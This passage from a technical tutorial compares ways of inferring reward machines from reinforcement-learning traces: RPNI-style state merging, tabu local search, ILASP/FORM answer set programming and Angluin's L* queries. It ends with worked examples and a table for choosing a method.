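Merging reduced the average from 1,349 nodes to 461 on the ten-state DFA problems. The effect was far larger on strings from parity games, a kind of two-player game on graphs. With six symbols and strings of length 10, merging reduced nearly 20.7 million nodes to 2,533. Those samples contain every string of the given length that has a definite answer, so many of the strings share the same endings.

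Merging may help much less with an agent's long episodes, because two nodes can merge only if everything recorded after them is identical. If the 50 episodes consisted of random presses of two buttons, they would typically share only the last few steps, and merging would remove fewer than 300 of the 50,000 nodes. Merging is more useful after the program has deleted empty steps or cut the traces.

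### State merging

RPNI-RM, the heuristic of Xu and colleagues, tries to merge the nodes of the prefix tree one pair at a time. If a merged state would have two targets for the same event, it merges those targets too. If it then finds two rewards for the same transition, it undoes the whole merge. When no merge is possible, it sends all missing transitions to a sink state.

On the button sample, with shorter prefixes first, the steps are:

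1. Merging a with ε fails, because b earned 1 after one and 0 after the other. The prefix a gets its own state, v1.
2. Merging b with ε works, so b leads from v0 back to v0.
3. Merging ab with ε would also merge aba with a, where b earned different rewards. Merging ab with a fails for the same reason. So ab gets its own state, v2.
4. Merging aba with ε works, and so does merging abb with ε. Both events lead from v2 back to v0.

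The result has three states and fits X, although it wrongly gives a second reward. Sending the missing transition, a in v1, to a sink adds a fourth state. If the program makes that transition a self-loop instead, the machine has as many states as the clique in the incompatibility graph. This proves that the machine is minimal without a solver call, so it is always worth comparing the state count with the clique size first.

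Merging can also go wrong on very small samples. Consider three traces over the events a, b and c:

- c, with reward 0
- abc, with rewards 0, 0, 0
- abbc, with rewards 0, 0, 0, 1

The traces allow RPNI-RM to merge a with ε. After that merge, c must earn 0 at the start, 0 after one b and 1 after two, which takes three states. A two-state machine fits the same traces if a and b each switch from v0 to v1, b switches back, and c earns 1 only in v1. RPNI-RM never undoes the merge, so it misses the smaller machine.

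RPNI runs in time polynomial in the total length of the traces, but the machine it returns can be far from minimal. JIRP loses its convergence guarantee when it uses RPNI, because the size of the hypothesis is no longer bounded. Laumen and colleagues mention a verification project that also used RPNI instead of a SAT or SMT solver to get small automata at a larger scale.

### Local search

Toro Icarte, Waldie and colleagues, whose cookie task appeared in the first section, search for a machine that helps predict what the agent will observe next. For each machine state and current event label, the program collects the set of labels that came next in the traces. It minimises the sum, over all steps, of the logarithm of the size of the set for that step's state and label. If only one label ever follows, the step adds log 1 = 0 to the sum.

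In the cookie task, an agent that enters a room after pressing the button may or may not find the cookie there, so a machine without memory has to allow for both outcomes. Once the agent has found one room empty, a machine that remembers this can predict that the cookie is in the other room, which lowers the objective. The method therefore favors useful memory even when a smaller machine already explains every reward.

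The search method is tabu search. It starts from a random machine with at most a chosen number of states, looks at all machines that differ in one transition, and moves to the best one it hasn't recently visited, even if the cost doesn't fall. On three partially observable tasks, the resulting agents clearly outperformed A3C, PPO and ACER, three standard deep reinforcement learning methods.

The same kind of search can minimise wrong rewards instead. For a fixed set of transitions, the best reward for each one is its most common recorded reward. In one three-state machine for the button sample, a leads from v0 back to v0, b leads from v0 to v1, and all other transitions are self-loops. This machine has one wrong reward, and no single change fixes it, so a search that accepts only improvements would stop there. Tabu search can first redirect b in the unused state v2 to v1, which leaves the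 error unchanged, and then redirect a in v0 to v2, which makes all the rewards match.

With five states and 16 labels, a local search compares 320 neighbours per move, and replaying the 50 long episodes on each takes 16 million steps. This is feasible, and memory use hardly grows with the number of states. A few wrong rewards raise the objective value but don't make the problem unsolvable. However, the search can miss the best machine, and failing to find one with n states doesn't prove that none exists.

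### Answer set programming

ILASP, the learner used in ISA and Prob-IRM, takes background rules, a list of rules that a machine may contain, and the traces as examples. It then searches for the shortest set of rules that explains the traces.

The program learns when an edge does not apply, rather than learning the edge's condition directly. For the condition "a and not b", one rule blocks the edge if a is absent and another blocks it if b is present. Parac and colleagues use this negative form because it reduces the search space and speeds up learning.

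*FORM* (Ardon, Parac and colleagues, 2025) counts the rules available to the learner. With U states, including an accepting and a rejecting one, at most k edges from one state to another, and P events, there are (U − 2)(U − 1)k possible edges and 2P possible blocking rules for each edge. If U = 6, k = 1 and P = 7, there are 20 edges and 280 blocking rules. Doubling the events to 14 doubles the blocking rules to 560, whereas the number of possible event labels rises from 128 to 16,384. Even so, the learner has to search through combinations of rules, and *FORM* warns that this quickly becomes infeasible as these numbers grow.

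FORM lets edges refer to the properties of objects. In one of the paper's examples, the agent has to visit all yellow checkpoints, then any blue one, and then the goal. An ordinary reward machine needs a separate state for every set of yellow checkpoints the agent may have visited, which makes 32 states for five checkpoints. FORM needs only two states, joined by an edge that applies once the agent has seen every yellow checkpoint.

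A FORM still needs memory, which it keeps as a list of everything observed since it entered its current state. Its number of states is therefore not comparable with that of an ordinary reward machine. The method also needs events that name an object and its colour, and it assumes that the only reward is 1 for completing the task. Ardon and colleagues report that it learned machines for tasks where traditional methods failed.

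### Asking for the missing traces

Exact inference is hard because the sample has gaps. Dana Angluin's L* algorithm fills these gaps by querying for the traces it needs. It keeps a table with a row for each prefix under consideration and a column for each continuation tried, and treats prefixes with identical rows as reaching the same state.

For the button task, the table first uses the continuations a and b. The rows for ε and ab are identical, so the first hypothesis has two states and rewards the first b after each new a. The trace abab refutes it. The difference shows when the agent continues with ab, so this becomes a third column:

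| Prefix | Reward for a | Reward for b | Last reward of ab |
|---|---|---|---|
| ε | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| a | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| ab | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| b | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| aa | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| aba | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| abb | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The first three rows are the states, and the other four show where the remaining transitions lead. Together they give the true button machine, with no free transitions. Eight episodes of at most five presses provide all the answers. L* needs only polynomially many questions, and the final machine is minimal, provided that something supplies a counterexample whenever the hypothesis is wrong.

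Getting the answers is difficult. An agent can press buttons in any order, but in a building it may have to cross a room with event c on the way from a to b. The sequence ab is then unattainable, which leaves a gap in the table. Even an attainable sequence may take many attempts. If each intended event succeeds 90% of the time, a sequence of 20 events succeeds in 12% of episodes. AFRAI-RL, the active algorithm in the *JIRP LRM* repository, uses reinforcement learning to produce the sequences it asks about.

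If some questions have no answer, the learner again has to find the smallest automaton that fits incomplete data. The algorithm of Laumen and colleagues and the earlier L*□ deal with such gaps, but for DFAs rather than reward machines. Choosing the questions well still reduces the data the solver has to handle.

### Choosing a method

Before choosing, it is worth building the prefix tree, looking for contradictions, and running state merging and the clique search. These steps are cheap. They show whether exact rewards are realistic and give an upper and a lower bound on the number of states. The thresholds in this table are rough, since they rest on the few measurements above:

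| Situation | Try first | When to switch |
|---|---|---|
| Up to about 7 states, exact rewards | SAT with breadth-first numbering, adding only failed traces | if the next refutation would exceed the time budget, use the merged machine |
| About 8 to 12 states, proof of minimality needed | SAT between the two bounds | if the bounds still differ at the time limit, report both |
| More states, or no proof needed | state merging | if the machine grows with every batch of traces, look for noise, then try local search |
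| Reward noise with a known bound | SMT with real-valued means | if no machine fits, check the bound and the events |
| Occasional wrong rewards or event labels | MaxSAT, or ILASP with penalties | if solving takes longer than the agent's training, try local search |
| Many events, but simple conditions | ILASP, or FORM if objects share properties | if few event labels actually occur, try SAT |
| A simulator that can produce any event sequence | L* | if questions remain unanswered, give the collected traces to a SAT solver |
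| Rewards predicted correctly, but the policy is poor | local search for better predictions | if more states don't improve the policy, add new events |

The run times in the solver's log help to decide when to stop. In the DFA-Inductor results, each additional state between 9 and 12 multiplied the mean time by roughly three to five. If refuting six states took two minutes and refuting seven took eight, refuting eight will probably take about half an hour. This estimate is crude because individual problems vary so much, but it is a better guide than the number of clauses.

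A program can also switch methods during learning. While the agent is still exploring, its hypothesis changes often, so a quick merged machine may be good enough. Once counterexamples become rare, the exact solver can run on the accumulated sample, with the merged machine's number of states as an upper bound. If the solver finds a smaller machine, the agent should continue exploring with it.
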